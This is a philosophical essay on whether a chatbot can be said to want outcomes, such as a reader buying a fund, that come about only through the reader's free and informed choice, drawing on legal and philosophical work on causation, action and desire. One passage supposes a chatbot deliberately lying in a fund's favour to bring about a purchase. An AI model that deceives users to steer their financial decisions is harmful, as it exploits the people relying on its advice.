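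A defender might answer that desires depend on what someone *would* do in other circumstances. An adviser who is telling the truth now, but would lie if the truth failed, is still disposed to bring about the purchase. This explains the desires of unscrupulous advisers, but not those of the sister, who would never lie. If her disposition can't count because it works only through her brother's informed choices, then people can want less from others the more firmly honest they are.

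Another problem is that whether a reader is informed can depend on facts the model doesn't know. Suppose the chatbot sends two women the same accurate recommendation, saying that nobody guarantees F. One reads it correctly, the other misses the word "nobody", and both buy. Only the first woman's choice is informed, so only hers breaks the chain, yet the chatbot wrote the same words with the same beliefs and aims in both cases. On Stalnaker's definition, what the chatbot wants depends on what its text would tend to bring about if the chatbot's own beliefs were true, so a misreading it doesn't know about can't change what it wants.

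Lies may still be better evidence of desire than honest advice is. We would expect a true statement about F's fees from a system that only wanted to answer the question, but a deliberate lie in F's favour, unlike the accidental falsehoods chatbots often produce, needs some other explanation. This would give the weak version of the argument a reason to treat deception differently. But the evidence would then be the lie itself, and it would be just as strong if the woman saw through the lie and kept her money in the bank.

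## Whether a free choice interrupts causation

Courts have their own reasons for treating a free choice as the end of a causal chain, and people in experiments treat it as only a partial interruption. Neither fact settles whether premise 3 is true. If causation is a relation in the world, then whether a free, deliberate and informed choice interrupts it doesn't depend on what courts, people in experiments or anyone else says.

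Someone who says that the woman's choice breaks the chain between the recommendation and her purchase might mean that the recommendation and the purchase have no causal connection. Or they might mean only that the recommendation is not *the* cause, which leaves room for it to be one cause among several. These claims are easy to confuse, but a person can insist that the spark, and not the oxygen, was the cause of a fire and still accept that the fire needed oxygen.

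### A thousand readers

Suppose a chatbot recommends F to 1,000 people and 30% of them buy it, but only 5% would have bought it without the recommendation. So 300 people buy F instead of 50, and the recommendation produces 250 extra purchases. Suppose also that every buyer is unhurried and well informed, and that nobody pressures them.

The recommendation is the only difference between the two situations, so if a free choice removed all causal connection between it and these 300 purchases, nothing would explain the extra 250. The figures are made up, but Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in their pension experiment.

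A defender of premise 3 could reply that an outcome can depend on something that didn't cause it, as the collision with the lorry in Lipton's example depended on the driver's earlier speeding. But the speeding didn't make a collision more likely, whereas the recommendation made readers, on average, six times as likely to buy F.

A cause also doesn't have to change the final outcome. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, describe two killers, Assassin and Backup, who set out to poison someone. Assassin poisons the victim's drink. If he hadn't, Backup would have, so the victim would have died either way, but Assassin still caused the death. Similarly, some of the 50 people who would have bought F anyway may have bought it because of the recommendation, though without it they would have come across F somewhere else. The recommendation may therefore have helped cause more than 250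 of the purchases.

Moore, whose list of conditions for an intervening act appeared earlier, also objects to the idea that a free act starts a new causal chain. According to Simester's *Causation in (Criminal) Law* (2017), Moore thinks criminal lawyers tend to treat the will as "an uncaused causer". But people choose for reasons, and Moore follows the philosopher Donald Davidson in thinking that reasons can be causes. A decision to buy F would then have causes, like any other event.

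Simester agrees, but points out that this doesn't settle whether the recommendation was one of the causes of the woman's decision. The decision might have come entirely from her upbringing and her dislike of high fees. Moore's argument therefore needs support from a comparison like the one between the 300 buyers and the 50, which gives a reason to count the recommendation among the causes.

### Feinberg on causing voluntary acts

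Joel Feinberg challenged Hart and Honoré on this point in his essay "Causing Voluntary Actions". People often trigger one another's actions, sometimes on purpose, and Feinberg saw nothing mysterious in one person causing another to act voluntarily.

If a slight, commonplace remark is enough to make someone act, their own character explains most of what they did, and we are more willing to treat the act as theirs alone. *Novus Actus and Beyond*, by the legal scholar Antje du Bois-Pedain, adds the opposite case, where it takes a very strong stimulus to get someone to do what they would otherwise almost certainly have resisted. The act then belongs partly to whoever supplied the stimulus, even though the other person still decided to do it.

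Feinberg also proposed replacing Hart and Honoré's rule with the principle that the more "expectable" behaviour is, voluntary or not, the less likely it is to cut off an earlier cause. Du Bois-Pedain takes this to cover typical reactions and unusual ones that the earlier actor had special reason to expect. On this view, our judgement about who caused what depends partly on what we expect of people. It also depends on our purposes, since someone asking why a quarrel started may pick out a different cause from someone trying to prevent the next one.

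Feinberg also complained that the exceptions Hart and Honoré allowed, such as the unlocked car, were ad hoc, unexplained and apparently unlimited, according to Moore's *Causation and Responsibility* (1999). Moore adds that Hart and Honoré's second edition dealt at length with providing opportunities and giving reasons, as "non-central" kinds of causing. This is awkward for anyone who relies on them for premise 3, because a non-central kind of causing is still a kind of causing, and recommending a fund gives someone a reason to buy it.

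Du Bois-Pedain builds on Feinberg by separating two stages of a court's inquiry. The court first works out how the harm came about, including whether the defendant's conduct played a part in it. It then makes an evaluative judgement about whether to hold the defendant responsible. The other person's free choice matters at the second stage, as one of several considerations that all come in degrees.

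Du Bois-Pedain applies this to *Wallace*, the case of the man who asked for euthanasia after an acid attack. He had hoped to recover some independence and was ready to endure more painful treatment for it. He asked to die only when doctors ruled out any improvement. In her view, only the strongest stimulus imaginable could have brought him to that decision, so the decision was at least as much his attacker's as his own. To conclude this, she does not have to deny that he thought carefully and knew what he was asking for.

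A chatbot's recommendation is usually a much lighter trigger. Suppose the woman tends to buy the first fund anyone mentions. Judged by the weight of the trigger, her purchase is mostly her own. But anyone who knew her would also expect it, and by Feinberg's other test this preserves the connection with the recommendation. Du Bois-Pedain deals with such conflicts by asking whether the earlier actor consciously exploited the other person's weakness. If so, the lightness of the trigger is no excuse. That may be a good rule for a criminal court, but applying it requires already knowing the earlier actor's aims, so it can't help determine whether the chatbot wanted the sale.

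Glanville Williams disagreed with Feinberg about who is responsible, but not obviously about how the world works. Williams thought a free act breaks the "moral connection" between an earlier act and its result, which fits his concession that the rule was not a scientific theory.

### A rule about causes or about responsibility

Moore thinks the law's causal words should refer to a real relation that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If that relation lacks a feature that a legal doctrine assumes, the law should drop or change the doctrine. Beebee (2013), in *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation*, examines Moore's later book, which shares its title with his 1999 article. She reports his conclusion that nothing in causation itself corresponds to the distinction between intervening causes and other causes. She agrees with this conclusion, though she rejects much of what Moore puts in place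 of the distinction.

Richard Wright, another legal theorist, instead argues in *The Nightmare and the Noble Dream* (2008) that Hart and Honoré's "common sense" principles combine two questions, one about natural causation and one about whom to hold legally responsible. He thinks Hart wanted to defend legal reasoning against sceptics who doubted that rules guide judges, and hoped to find firm principles in ordinary language. Wright calls the result an "abject failure". But in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility* (2024), he also accuses Moore of relying too much on his own intuitions about causation.

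One of Simester's examples supports Wright's charge. D beats V unconscious and leaves him in a dangerous part of a city, where T, a member of a rival gang, finds him and deliberately shoots him dead. D had foreseen that this might happen. Under criminal law, D did not kill V, but D would typically be liable for the death in tort law. Whether the beating is causally connected to the death can't depend on which branch of law applies, so the difference must come from what each branch is for.

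Simester thinks criminal courts are protecting people from becoming criminals through somebody else's deliberate choice. In *Porter v Honey*, an estate agent put up a For Sale board when no other board was on the property. A competitor later added a second, and a court convicted the first agent of displaying a board at the same time as another. The House of Lords quashed the conviction. Simester argues that a criminal conviction is personal, so it should depend on what the person convicted does. The principle has less force in tort law, where the main consequence is usually having to pay damages.

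This is a persuasive defence of the legal rule, but it does not support premise 3 as a claim about causation, because we can say that a recommendation led 250 people to buy a fund without convicting anyone of a crime.

### Free acts as new beginnings

The boldest defence of premise 3 is that Moore is wrong about decisions. Libertarians about free will believe that people sometimes act freely, and that they couldn't if earlier events had settled what they would do. Some of them also believe in *agent causation*, in which the person, not just an event inside the person, causes the act. On this view, a free choice begins something new. As du Bois-Pedain explains, some philosophers have concluded that an act under one person's control can't also be someone else's doing.

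A libertarian can make the point more precise with a well-known theory of causation, which Wright favours. On this theory, a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the effect. The spark, for example, is a necessary part of a set that also includes the oxygen and the dry wood. If the woman's choice was free in the libertarian's sense, no set of earlier conditions was sufficient for it. She could have read the same words in the same mood and kept her money. The recommendation was therefore not a necessary part of any sufficient set, and by this test it didn't cause her choice.

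But this reasoning would also rule out causes where nobody makes a choice. On the standard view in physics, nothing determines exactly when a radioactive atom will decay. Suppose a technician puts radioactive material beside a detector, which raises the chance of an alarm in the next minute from 5% to 30%, and the material sets it off. The earlier conditions weren't sufficient for the alarm, but it would be strange to say that the technician had no causal connection with it, because one event can influence another without guaranteeing it.

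American and English courts sometimes use a similar idea when nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise. According to Moore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they in effect ask whether the harm would have had the same chance of occurring without the defendant's act. By that test, the recommendation has a causal role even if every reader has libertarian freedom. If they do, there may be no fact about which of the 300 buyers would have kept their money if the chatbot had recommended nothing, but we should still expect about 250 more purchases with the recommendation than without it.

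Agent causation doesn't exclude other kinds of cause either. Steward, who defends it, separates the question of who or what did something from the question of which factors mattered. She quotes Sterling Lamprecht, who imagines hearing a knock at his door. Learning that blows on solid wood produce sound wouldn't satisfy him, because he wants to know who is there. Similarly, the woman is the answer to who bought F, but an answer to what mattered to whether she bought it should also include the recommendation.

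Premise 3 applies only to choices that are deliberate and informed. A libertarian could go further and make the break complete by saying that reasons have no influence at all on free choices. But a choice that no reason could influence would hardly be deliberate, and it would make no difference whether the person was informed.

### Influence that weakens

A more modest defence is that causation comes in degrees and weakens as it passes through people's choices, rather than ending at them.

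Simester compares people with minds of their own to a turbulent stream that later divides in two. Someone who drops a ping-pong ball into the stream decides where it starts but, after enough turbulence, has no control over which channel it enters. Similarly, Simester thinks, so many past and present influences affect people's decisions that someone who merely gives them an opportunity doesn't have enough control to count as causing what they do through a continuous physical process. There are exceptions, such as a threat so frightening that fear dominates the person's motives. Whoever makes the threat then has enough control, as if the ball had an engine to drive it through the turbulence.

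We can check whether the stream has swamped the effect of the starting position by dropping 1,000 balls on each side and counting how many from each group end up in the right-hand channel. Counts of 50 and 300 would show that the starting side made a difference, while roughly equal counts would show no detectable difference. The recommendation in the invented example clearly makes a detectable difference, but a passing mention of F in an answer about something else might not.

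Simester himself doesn't think the comparison supports premise 3. He sees no reason why people should become too complex for others to cause their responses at exactly the point where they become free, deliberate and informed. Sometimes careful thought even makes people easier to predict. Suppose an accurate recommendation states that F is the same as the woman's current fund but charges half as much. She will probably switch if she reads it carefully, but her response is harder to predict if she only glances at it.

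Moore rejects intervening causes and suggests instead that a cause weakens in proportion to the number of events between it and its effect. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may have been necessary for somebody to lose business today, but too many events separate the two for the crossing to count as a cause.

Beebee objects that nobody can count events in the way this requires. A wedding is one event, but so is each step the bride takes and each verse of a hymn. She also doubts that people think of effects as fading steadily. A tribunal in New Zealand hears Maori claims about the effects of government policies going back to 1840. Yet Moore wants to say that a streetcar driver's speeding early in a journey was too remote a cause of the injury when a tree fell on the streetcar later in the same journey. No single rate of fading fits both cases. Alexander (2011), in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries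 of Causation in the Law*, likewise concludes that Moore's graded notion of causation has counterintuitive results. Moore had already noticed in 1999 that a row of dominoes seems to pass on its push however long the row is.

Influence can still weaken as it passes from one person to another, without any single choice ending it. Suppose that, in the example of the thousand readers, everyone who buys F recommends it to one new friend, with the same effect as the chatbot's recommendation. The 250 extra buyers then lead to about 63 extra buyers among their friends. Those 63 lead to about 16 more, then 4, then 1. By then the chatbot's influence has almost disappeared.

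In the savings case, only one person's choice comes between the recommendation and the purchase. How much that choice weakens the connection depends on how readily people follow the advice, which researchers can measure. Premise 3 requires the connection to fall to zero whenever a choice is free, deliberate and informed, and the idea of gradual weakening doesn't imply that.

### *A* cause and *the* cause

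Even if the recommendation is causally connected to the purchase, it may not be *the* cause. Many philosophers have thought this distinction unimportant. John Stuart Mill wrote that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that we have no right, philosophically speaking, to call just one of them the cause. David Lewis said he had nothing to say about the "principles of invidious discrimination" that people use when they single out a cause.

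Hitchcock and Knobe take the distinction more seriously. They separate *causal structure*, which is the full pattern of what depends on what, from *actual causation*, which is the relation people have in mind when they say that a particular factor caused an outcome. They write causal structure as a set of equations. A simple version for the savings case, in which the woman buys F if either the chatbot or her sister recommends it, would be:

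- D = R or S
- P = D

Here R means that the chatbot recommends F, S that the woman's sister recommends it, D that the woman decides to buy it, and P that she buys it. Her decision is a separate part of the structure, but the recommendation is still part of it too. If her sister says nothing, the woman buys F if the chatbot recommends it and not otherwise.

The equations don't determine which factor we call the cause. Hitchcock and Knobe think that people single out causes because doing so helps them decide what to change. A student who failed a test would not have failed if she had drunk less the night before, or if a lion had eaten the teacher. Both statements may be true, but only the drinking is worth thinking about. Similarly, it makes more sense to stop the professor from taking pens than to stop the assistant, who was allowed to. So although our interests and rules guide which factor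 we select, making that selection is part of what the concept of a cause is for.

This gives premise 3 some support. If the woman regrets buying F and wants to do better next time, her own decision is the natural thing to change, so it makes sense for her to call it the cause. But suppose a financial regulator wants to prevent the 250 extra purchases. Changing one recommendation would be much easier than changing 250 people's decisions, so the regulator has good reason to call the recommendation the cause. The buyers' choices are equally free in both cases, so freedom alone can't determine which factor is the cause.

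Premise 3 is therefore false if it denies any causal connection, unless reasons can't influence free choices. If it is only a claim about which factor to call the cause, it is true for some purposes and false for others. This milder claim does little to support the intervening-choice argument unless premise 2 is also changed to say that an agent brings about only the outcomes of which it is *the* cause. But it would be odd to conclude that a person who organises a surprise party doesn't bring it about, just because the guests' decisions to come are also among its causes. The philosopher Fred Dretske was puzzled by whether causing another person to act can make the result one's own doing. That is a question about action, and a rule for choosing among causes doesn't answer it.

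## Doing something through another person's action

A person can be one of the causes of an event without having done it. A house can't burn down unless somebody builds it first, but we don't say that builders burn houses down. So a defender of the intervening-choice argument could accept that the recommendation helped cause the woman's purchase and still insist that buying F was her doing, not the chatbot's. If "bring about" in premise 2 just means "do", this reply might save the argument.

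### How descriptions of actions take in effects

We often describe what people do by its effects. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, describes a man who flicks a switch by moving his finger, which turns on a light and alerts a prowler. We can say the man did anything from moving his finger to alerting the prowler. Feinberg named this the *accordion effect*, because we can stretch a description of an action to include more of its effects or squeeze it to include fewer. Davidson states the principle as "an agent causes what his actions cause".

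The man did not need to know about the prowler, as long as he was doing something intentionally. Davidson imagines a naval officer who presses a button to call for tea and instead fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer sank the ship. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would still have sunk, but he would not have sunk it.

The accordion effect extends an action that somebody has already performed, so it can't show that a chatbot acts at all. If writing the recommendation wasn't an intentional act under any description, there is no action to extend. Even if the purchase were something the chatbot did, it wouldn't follow that the chatbot wanted it, because the accordion effect can take in outcomes that nobody wanted, such as the prowler's being alerted.

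Philosophers disagree about how many actions the man with the switch performed. Davidson thinks there was only one, with several descriptions. In another of his examples, a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she doesn't need to do anything more for the poison to kill him. Davidson concludes that her killing the king is the same action as her moving her hand, described by its result. *Agents and their actions* argues instead that when someone does one thing by doing another, these are not typically the same action.

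In the savings case, suppose the chatbot persuaded the woman by recommending F. Davidson would say that the persuading and the recommending were one action, and his critics might say they were two, but on either view the chatbot did both.

### Where the stretching stops

In a footnote, Davidson considers an action whose effects run through a second person. Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford dead. Jones certainly didn't shoot Clifford, and Davidson says we may or may not say that Jones killed him. But Davidson still applies his general principle, so if what Jones did caused Clifford's death, then Jones caused it. What we can attribute to Jones therefore depends on whether the verb is "shot", "killed" or "caused".

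*What is the accordion effect?* (Fockner, 2013) explains that Feinberg's own version was stricter. It requires a specific verb for causing the effect, as "kill" is for causing death. If a driver runs a stop light and causes an accident, the accordion effect doesn't apply, because English has no verb "to accident". Even when such a verb exists, it may not apply if another person comes in between. Causing someone to move his finger, for example, isn't the same as moving his finger.

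The philosopher Michael Bratman found this dependence on vocabulary artificial. Fockner replies that Feinberg was using the accordion effect in the opposite direction, to show that ordinary sentences about actions, such as "Peter killed Paul", contain a hidden claim about causes. That claim is already explicit in "Peter caused Paul's death", so Feinberg had nothing to uncover there. If Fockner is right, we can infer little from Feinberg's restriction about how far an action's effects extend.

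In *MAKING Metaphysics*, Byrne argues that breaking, flooding, melting and killing all involve a relation that is different from causing and can't be defined in terms of it. One pattern he finds is that a person who merely gets someone else to willingly break a thing has not broken it. If Annie tells Ben to throw a rock at a window and he does, she causes the window to break, but she doesn't break it.

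The same difference between causing and doing appears where no human choice intervenes. In one of Byrne's examples, Annie puts sandbags in her doorway as a river rises, and the water goes into Ben's house instead. She has caused his house to flood, but she hasn't flooded it. In another, the wind upsets a bear, which jumps up and down on a branch until it snaps. The wind caused the branch to break but didn't break it. So the fact that the chatbot didn't buy F doesn't support the intervening-choice argument, because it isn't evidence that the woman's free choice broke the connection between the chatbot and the purchase.

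David Lewis tried to explain why another person's decision seems to matter so much. In an example from Lewis (1986), *Postscripts to "Causation"*, you give poisoned chocolates to a host, who unsuspectingly serves them to a guest. You have killed the guest. But if you tell the host about the poison and persuade him to serve the chocolates anyway, it seems you haven't. Lewis thought killing someone means causing the death in a way that doesn't depend on many circumstances being just right. Out of respect, we assume that other people weigh many considerations before making a serious decision, so we don't treat their cooperation as something anyone could count on.

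Lewis imagines hiring a thug who would never think twice about killing for a small fee. The thug is as reliable as a machine, but we may still hesitate to say that whoever hired him killed the victim. Lewis suggests that we might hesitate only out of politeness to the thug, in which case the person who hired him is literally a killer. Alternatively, the meaning of "kill" might exclude causal chains that pass through someone else's knowing decision to kill. Lewis sees little reason to prefer one answer over the other, and both allow that hiring the thug caused the death.

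Byrne rejects Lewis's account of killing and similar verbs. Suppose Robin shoots an arrow through the crowd at Waterloo Station, and it narrowly misses every passenger before breaking a window. The result depended on exactly where each passenger was, but Robin still broke the window. This is a good objection to Lewis's definition, but it doesn't affect his suggestion that when we say a persuader "didn't do it", we may be expressing respect for the person who decided. Such respect is a poor basis for working out what the persuader brought about.

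### Why paying Jimmy isn't wiggling his ears

Dretske (1992), in *The Metaphysics Of Freedom*, compares pressing a button with offering money. If Dretske presses a button wired to a bell, he rings the bell. If he offers Jimmy a dollar to wiggle his ears, Jimmy comes to believe that wiggling them will earn him the dollar, and he wiggles them. Dretske asks why he has rung the bell in the first case but hasn't wiggled Jimmy's ears in the second.

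The puzzle isn't only about wording. Dretske thinks people's beliefs and desires cause their actions. Those beliefs and desires have causes too, many of them outside the person's control. If the causes of a cause also cause its effect, then things outside our control seem to make us do whatever we do. Jimmy would then differ from the bell only in having a more complicated switch.

Dretske's answer distinguishes Jimmy's action from the movement of his ears. The action is a process in which Jimmy's reasons make his ears move, and the movement is the product of that process. The offer gave Jimmy a reason, and the reason made his ears move, so the offer helped to cause the movement. But it doesn't follow that the offer caused the process, which is the wiggling itself. Similarly, someone who presses the button sends a current to the bell, but the electrician wired the bell so that a current rings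 it.

Dretske accepts that he could wiggle Jimmy's ears by triggering a reflex, just as a sudden movement towards someone's face makes them blink. The offer therefore fails to count as Dretske wiggling Jimmy's ears because it works through Jimmy's reasons, not because it works through his body.

McCann, in *Dretske on the Metaphysics of Freedom*, objects that a process can itself be an effect. Dretske's pressing of the button is also a process in which reasons make part of a body move, and it causes the bell to ring. McCann sees no reason why a process that can cause something can't also be caused by something else. The offer could then set off Jimmy's whole action. McCann adds that the offer might even play the same role as the electrician, because it completes the reason that, on Dretske's own theory, explains why Jimmy's ears move as they do.

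This objection seems right, so Dretske's distinction probably doesn't show that nobody else can cause Jimmy to act. It also doesn't fully solve the original puzzle. If the offer caused Jimmy's ears to move, it's still unclear why causing them to move isn't wiggling them, when causing the bell to ring by pressing the button is ringing it. Part of the answer may be Byrne's point that many verbs require more than causing the result.

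But Dretske is right that an action and its product are different things, and this distinction resolves much of the puzzle. If Dretske got Jimmy to wiggle his ears, then Dretske influenced what happened, even though the wiggling was Jimmy's. Dretske himself notes that a person may be legally, morally and causally responsible for the result of an action without having performed it. In the savings case, the buying can be entirely the woman's action even though the chatbot is among the causes of its results.

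### A second person inside an action

Some philosophers go further and deny that an agent acts at all when its intention can be carried out only through another person's intention. If they are right, the chatbot might seem to have done nothing once the woman became involved.

Their dispute arises from the *causal theory of action*, on which a movement is an intentional action if the agent's intention, or a similar mental state, causes it in the right way. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) quotes a case from Davidson that shows why the theory needs the words "in the right way". A climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows he could do so by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused this movement, but he didn't let go intentionally.

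In 1979, Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who can read a patient's intentions from her brain. The patient intends to raise her arm. The neurophysiologist sees this, decides to go along with it and stimulates her nerves, and her arm rises as she intended. Peacocke denied that the patient had raised her arm, because he thought people must originate their own actions. He proposed that a movement is an agent's own action only if the causal chain from the agent's intention to the movement doesn't run through another person's intentions.

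John Bishop thought this went too far. In his 1989 book *Natural Agency*, he describes an assistant who holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The assistant does this intentionally and could let go at any moment, but it is still the patient who moves her arm. Bishop thinks the cases differ because the neurophysiologist controls how the patient's body moves, even if his policy is always to match her intentions, whereas the assistant only keeps a connection open.

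To make this precise, Bishop proposed a condition on the signals that tell the brain where an arm is and what its muscles are doing. If any such signals guide the movement, his condition requires that they return to the patient's brain and not to somebody else's. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* replies that the neurophysiologist could pass these signals on to the patient, just as he passed her intentions on to her nerves. This would meet Bishop's condition, but the neurophysiologist would still be in charge.

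The review *Natural Agency, by John Bishop* raises the opposite problem. Suppose the helper has to watch how the patient moves and keep adjusting his hold on the nerve. The signals now go to the helper as well as the patient, or even instead of her, but she still seems to be moving her own arm. Buckareff instead emphasises the neurophysiologist's power to make sure that what *he* intends is what happens. On this account he needn't be present, because a device he had programmed to carry out his intentions would interfere with the patient's agency in the same way.

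In all these cases, the second agent comes between a person's intention and the movement of that person's own body, and the dispute is about whether the first person has acted. When one person persuades another, the first has acted before the second begins. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* also makes this distinction, describing ordinary interactions between people as a chain that starts with one person's action and ends with another's.

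The woman reads about F after the chatbot has finished writing, so even if Peacocke's ban is correct, it doesn't apply to her and gives no reason to deny that the chatbot recommended F. A closer parallel to the neurophysiologist would be an employee who sees what the chatbot is about to write, decides whether he agrees and types the reply himself. We might then doubt whether the chatbot had replied at all. A technician who keeps the servers running would be more like the assistant holding the wires.

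People expect direct control only over their own bodies. The man with the switch has indirect control over the light, which won't come on if the bulb has burnt out, but he still turns it on when the bulb works. A defender of the intervening-choice argument therefore can't extend Bishop's reason from the medical examples to the chatbot. The neurophysiologist leaves the patient with at best indirect control over her own arm, while the chatbot has at best indirect control over someone else's money.

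A person can bring something about without directly controlling it, even when it is the movement of her own limb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) describes a person who uses her right arm to push her paralysed left arm along a path. The left arm's movement is only an effect of what she does with her right arm, not one of her actions. Yet she has still brought it about that her left arm is now on the table.

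### Buying the fund and owning it

So the chatbot may have persuaded the woman to buy F, but it didn't buy F itself, because it didn't pay for F and doesn't own it. She would still have been the buyer if she had left the chatbot to place orders through her brokerage account, so her free choice isn't what prevents the chatbot from being the buyer.

In *Proxy Agency*, Ludwig (2017) discusses cases with this structure, in which what one agent does counts, under the right conditions, as another agent's doing something. For example, when a corporation's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, the corporation files for bankruptcy. *Proxy Responsibility* mentions lack of time and lack of expertise among the reasons for acting through someone else, and either could explain why the woman uses a chatbot. Whether or not a chatbot can be a proxy in the full sense, the name on the account determines who bought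 F, but not whose behaviour led to the purchase.

"The purchase" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that "the turning on of the light" can refer to what the person did, the light's coming on, or the whole process. In the same way, "the purchase" can mean the woman's act of buying, the change that leaves her owning F, or everything from the recommendation onwards. Of these, only the act of buying has to be hers alone.

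McCann uses the term *result* for the event that an action consists in bringing about. The result is necessary for the action but can also happen without it. The woman can't buy F without coming to own it, but she could also come to own it by inheriting it from her aunt.

The dispositional theory defines a desire by a state of affairs, not by an act that the agent itself performs. Suppose a father brings it about that his son's room is tidy, either by tidying it himself or by asking his son to. If the son does it, the tidying is the son's act, but the room is just as tidy, and the father's request is part of the reason. The fact that the father didn't tidy the room himself wouldn't show that he had failed to bring this about.

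The woman's ownership of F can have several causes even if she owns it only through her own act, which a defender could say makes ownership special. Smith alone shot Clifford, and on Davidson's principle both Smith and Jones caused his death. If the defender means that nobody can bring about a state of affairs through another person's act, that restates premises 2 and 3, and the fact that the chatbot didn't buy F doesn't support them.

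The outcome might instead be "she buys F", which includes an act. The act is still hers, and the chatbot needn't perform it to bring about the outcome. If the outcome is "she buys F because she has thought it over and decided to", the chatbot couldn't bring it about by placing the order itself. It would have to give her something to think about and leave the decision to her.

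## What wanting an outcome requires of the path to it

Premise 1 of the intervening-choice argument is that wanting an outcome is being disposed to bring it about. This leaves out Stalnaker's clause about beliefs. Restoring it changes how well premise 1 fits with premise 2, that nobody brings about what comes after a break in the causal chain.

### Three versions of the theory

In the simple version of the dispositional theory, wanting p is just being disposed to bring p about. In Stalnaker's version, it is being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring p about if the agent's beliefs were true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Smith has defended a third version, in which wanting p is being disposed to act in ways the agent believes are likely to bring p about.

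Suppose a farmer who wants rain dances because he believes that dancing brings it. Dancing doesn't bring rain, so he isn't exercising a disposition to bring rain about, and the simple version wrongly implies that his dancing gives us no reason to think he wants rain. The other two versions avoid this mistake, because dancing would bring rain if his beliefs were true, and he is doing what he believes will bring it.

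Suppose a chatbot believes it is writing dialogue for a novel in which an adviser recommends fund F. In fact, a real woman has asked about her savings, and the text leads her to buy F. The chatbot has no idea that the text could lead to a purchase. If its beliefs were true, the text would become part of a novel and nobody would buy anything. So on Stalnaker's version and on Smith's, writing the text gives us no reason to think the chatbot wanted her to buy F.

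The actual causal route therefore matters only on the simple version. Even there, it doesn't settle what the chatbot wants, because a disposition concerns what would happen in many circumstances. If the same model would buy F for the woman as soon as she linked it to her brokerage account, it is disposed to bring about the purchase without anyone else's choice intervening. Premises 2 and 3 would then show only that it wasn't exercising that disposition when it wrote her a recommendation.

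A defender of the argument could try to apply premise 2 to what the chatbot believes. If the chatbot expects the woman to think over its advice and freely follow it, then she also chooses freely in the world where its beliefs are true. By premise 2, its text wouldn't bring about the purchase in that world either.

This would add a restriction to Stalnaker's definition that serves no purpose there. Stanley, in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, explains that Stalnaker defines beliefs and desires by how they guide action, and that for this purpose they need only distinguish between alternative possibilities. An agent deciding whether to recommend F has to distinguish the possibilities in which the woman ends up owning F from those in which she doesn't, and judge which are more likely if it recommends F. It can do this whether or not she has a decision to make along the way.

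In Smith's version, the same move would make what people want depend on their views about causation. A solicitor might read Glanville Williams and come to believe that persuading people never causes what they do. If talking to her grown-up son is all she can do to get him to see a dentist, she now believes that nothing she can do is likely to bring about his going, in Williams's narrow sense of "bring about". Smith's version would then imply that she no longer wants him to go, although she still does and will probably keep urging him to.

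### Wants that depend on other people

The Encyclopedia illustrates Smith's version with John, who wants Janet to love him. On this version, wanting this means being disposed to do whatever he believes is likely to make her love him. The entry gives this example right after one about wanting a mango and doesn't treat it as a special case. John might also want Janet to marry him, which she can do only by deciding to. This second example avoids a reply that a defender could make to the first, that Janet's love isn't a free and deliberate act because people seldom decide to fall in love.

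People often want outcomes that depend on other people's free choices. A general who orders his army to take a hill wants the hill taken, though he never fires a shot himself. Soldiers usually have a legal duty to obey, which might make their choices less than free, so suppose he commands volunteers who can go home whenever they like. A campaigner who spends months knocking on doors wants to win the election, even though voting is secret, nobody pressures the voters, and many of them study the candidates carefully.

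The closest parallel to a model that acts only by text is a paralysed man who can act only by speaking. When he wants a drink, an open window or a letter to his bank, he has to ask his carer, who decides whether to do it. If the carer's free choice meant that we couldn't attribute a desire to the man, nothing he said would show that he wanted the window open.

According to premise 1, knocking on doors shows that the campaigner wants to win only if it exercises a disposition to bring about her victory, and premises 2 and 3 rule that out. So a defender who says that these people's efforts show what they want, whatever happens afterwards, has to drop this requirement for them. It would then be arbitrary to keep it for a chatbot.

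The cases therefore show that the strong version of the argument works only if "bring about" changes meaning from one premise to the next. If people don't bring about what others freely choose, premise 1 is false, because the campaigner wants to win and winning depends entirely on voters' choices. If people do bring about what others freely choose, premises 2 and 3 can't both be true, because the campaigner can bring about her victory by persuading people to vote for her.

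The path to an outcome can still be part of what a person wants. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) describe Millie, who is eating a cookie and says she wants to drink some milk. The only milk in the fridge has gone off, and she isn't disposed to drink it. They argue that Millie does want to drink milk, but that only some ways of drinking it would satisfy her desire. They call such desires *ways-specific*.

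John's desire is probably ways-specific too. If he gave Janet a love potion, or threatened her until she married him, he would not have what he wanted. Her free choice is part of the outcome he wants, not a step on the way to it. In the same way, a chatbot might want the woman to buy F only if she has thought about it and understands what she is buying. Another chatbot might want a purchase that nobody had to decide on, but premise 3 is supposed to apply to all chatbots, not just those with that desire.

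### Three replies on behalf of the argument

One reply is that we have much more evidence of what people want than what they get others to do. In their introduction to the essay collection *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) report the view of one contributor, Alvarez, that desires show in actions, in what people say and in feelings such as anticipated pleasure. For example, John blushes when Janet walks in, and the paralysed man licks his lips and would drink if someone held a straw to his mouth. So perhaps we can attribute these desires without relying on anything that depends on another person's choice.

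This may explain how we find out what people want, but it doesn't rescue premise 1, which is about what wanting is. A blush isn't a disposition to bring anything about. The reply does point to a difference between people and models. A model that acts only by text has no face to read, and if it writes "I hope you'll buy F", that is just more text. However, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that researchers have complete access to what happens inside a language model, even though they have less behavioural evidence than they do for humans. The reply therefore gives some support to the weak conclusion that what readers do is poor evidence of what a model wants, but none to the claim that readers' choices can't show what it wants.

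Foreseeing how others will respond might also matter. The general knows that his volunteers trust him, and the campaigner knows which streets are full of undecided voters. Perhaps wanting an outcome that depends on other people's choices requires being able to predict those choices, which a chatbot can't do.

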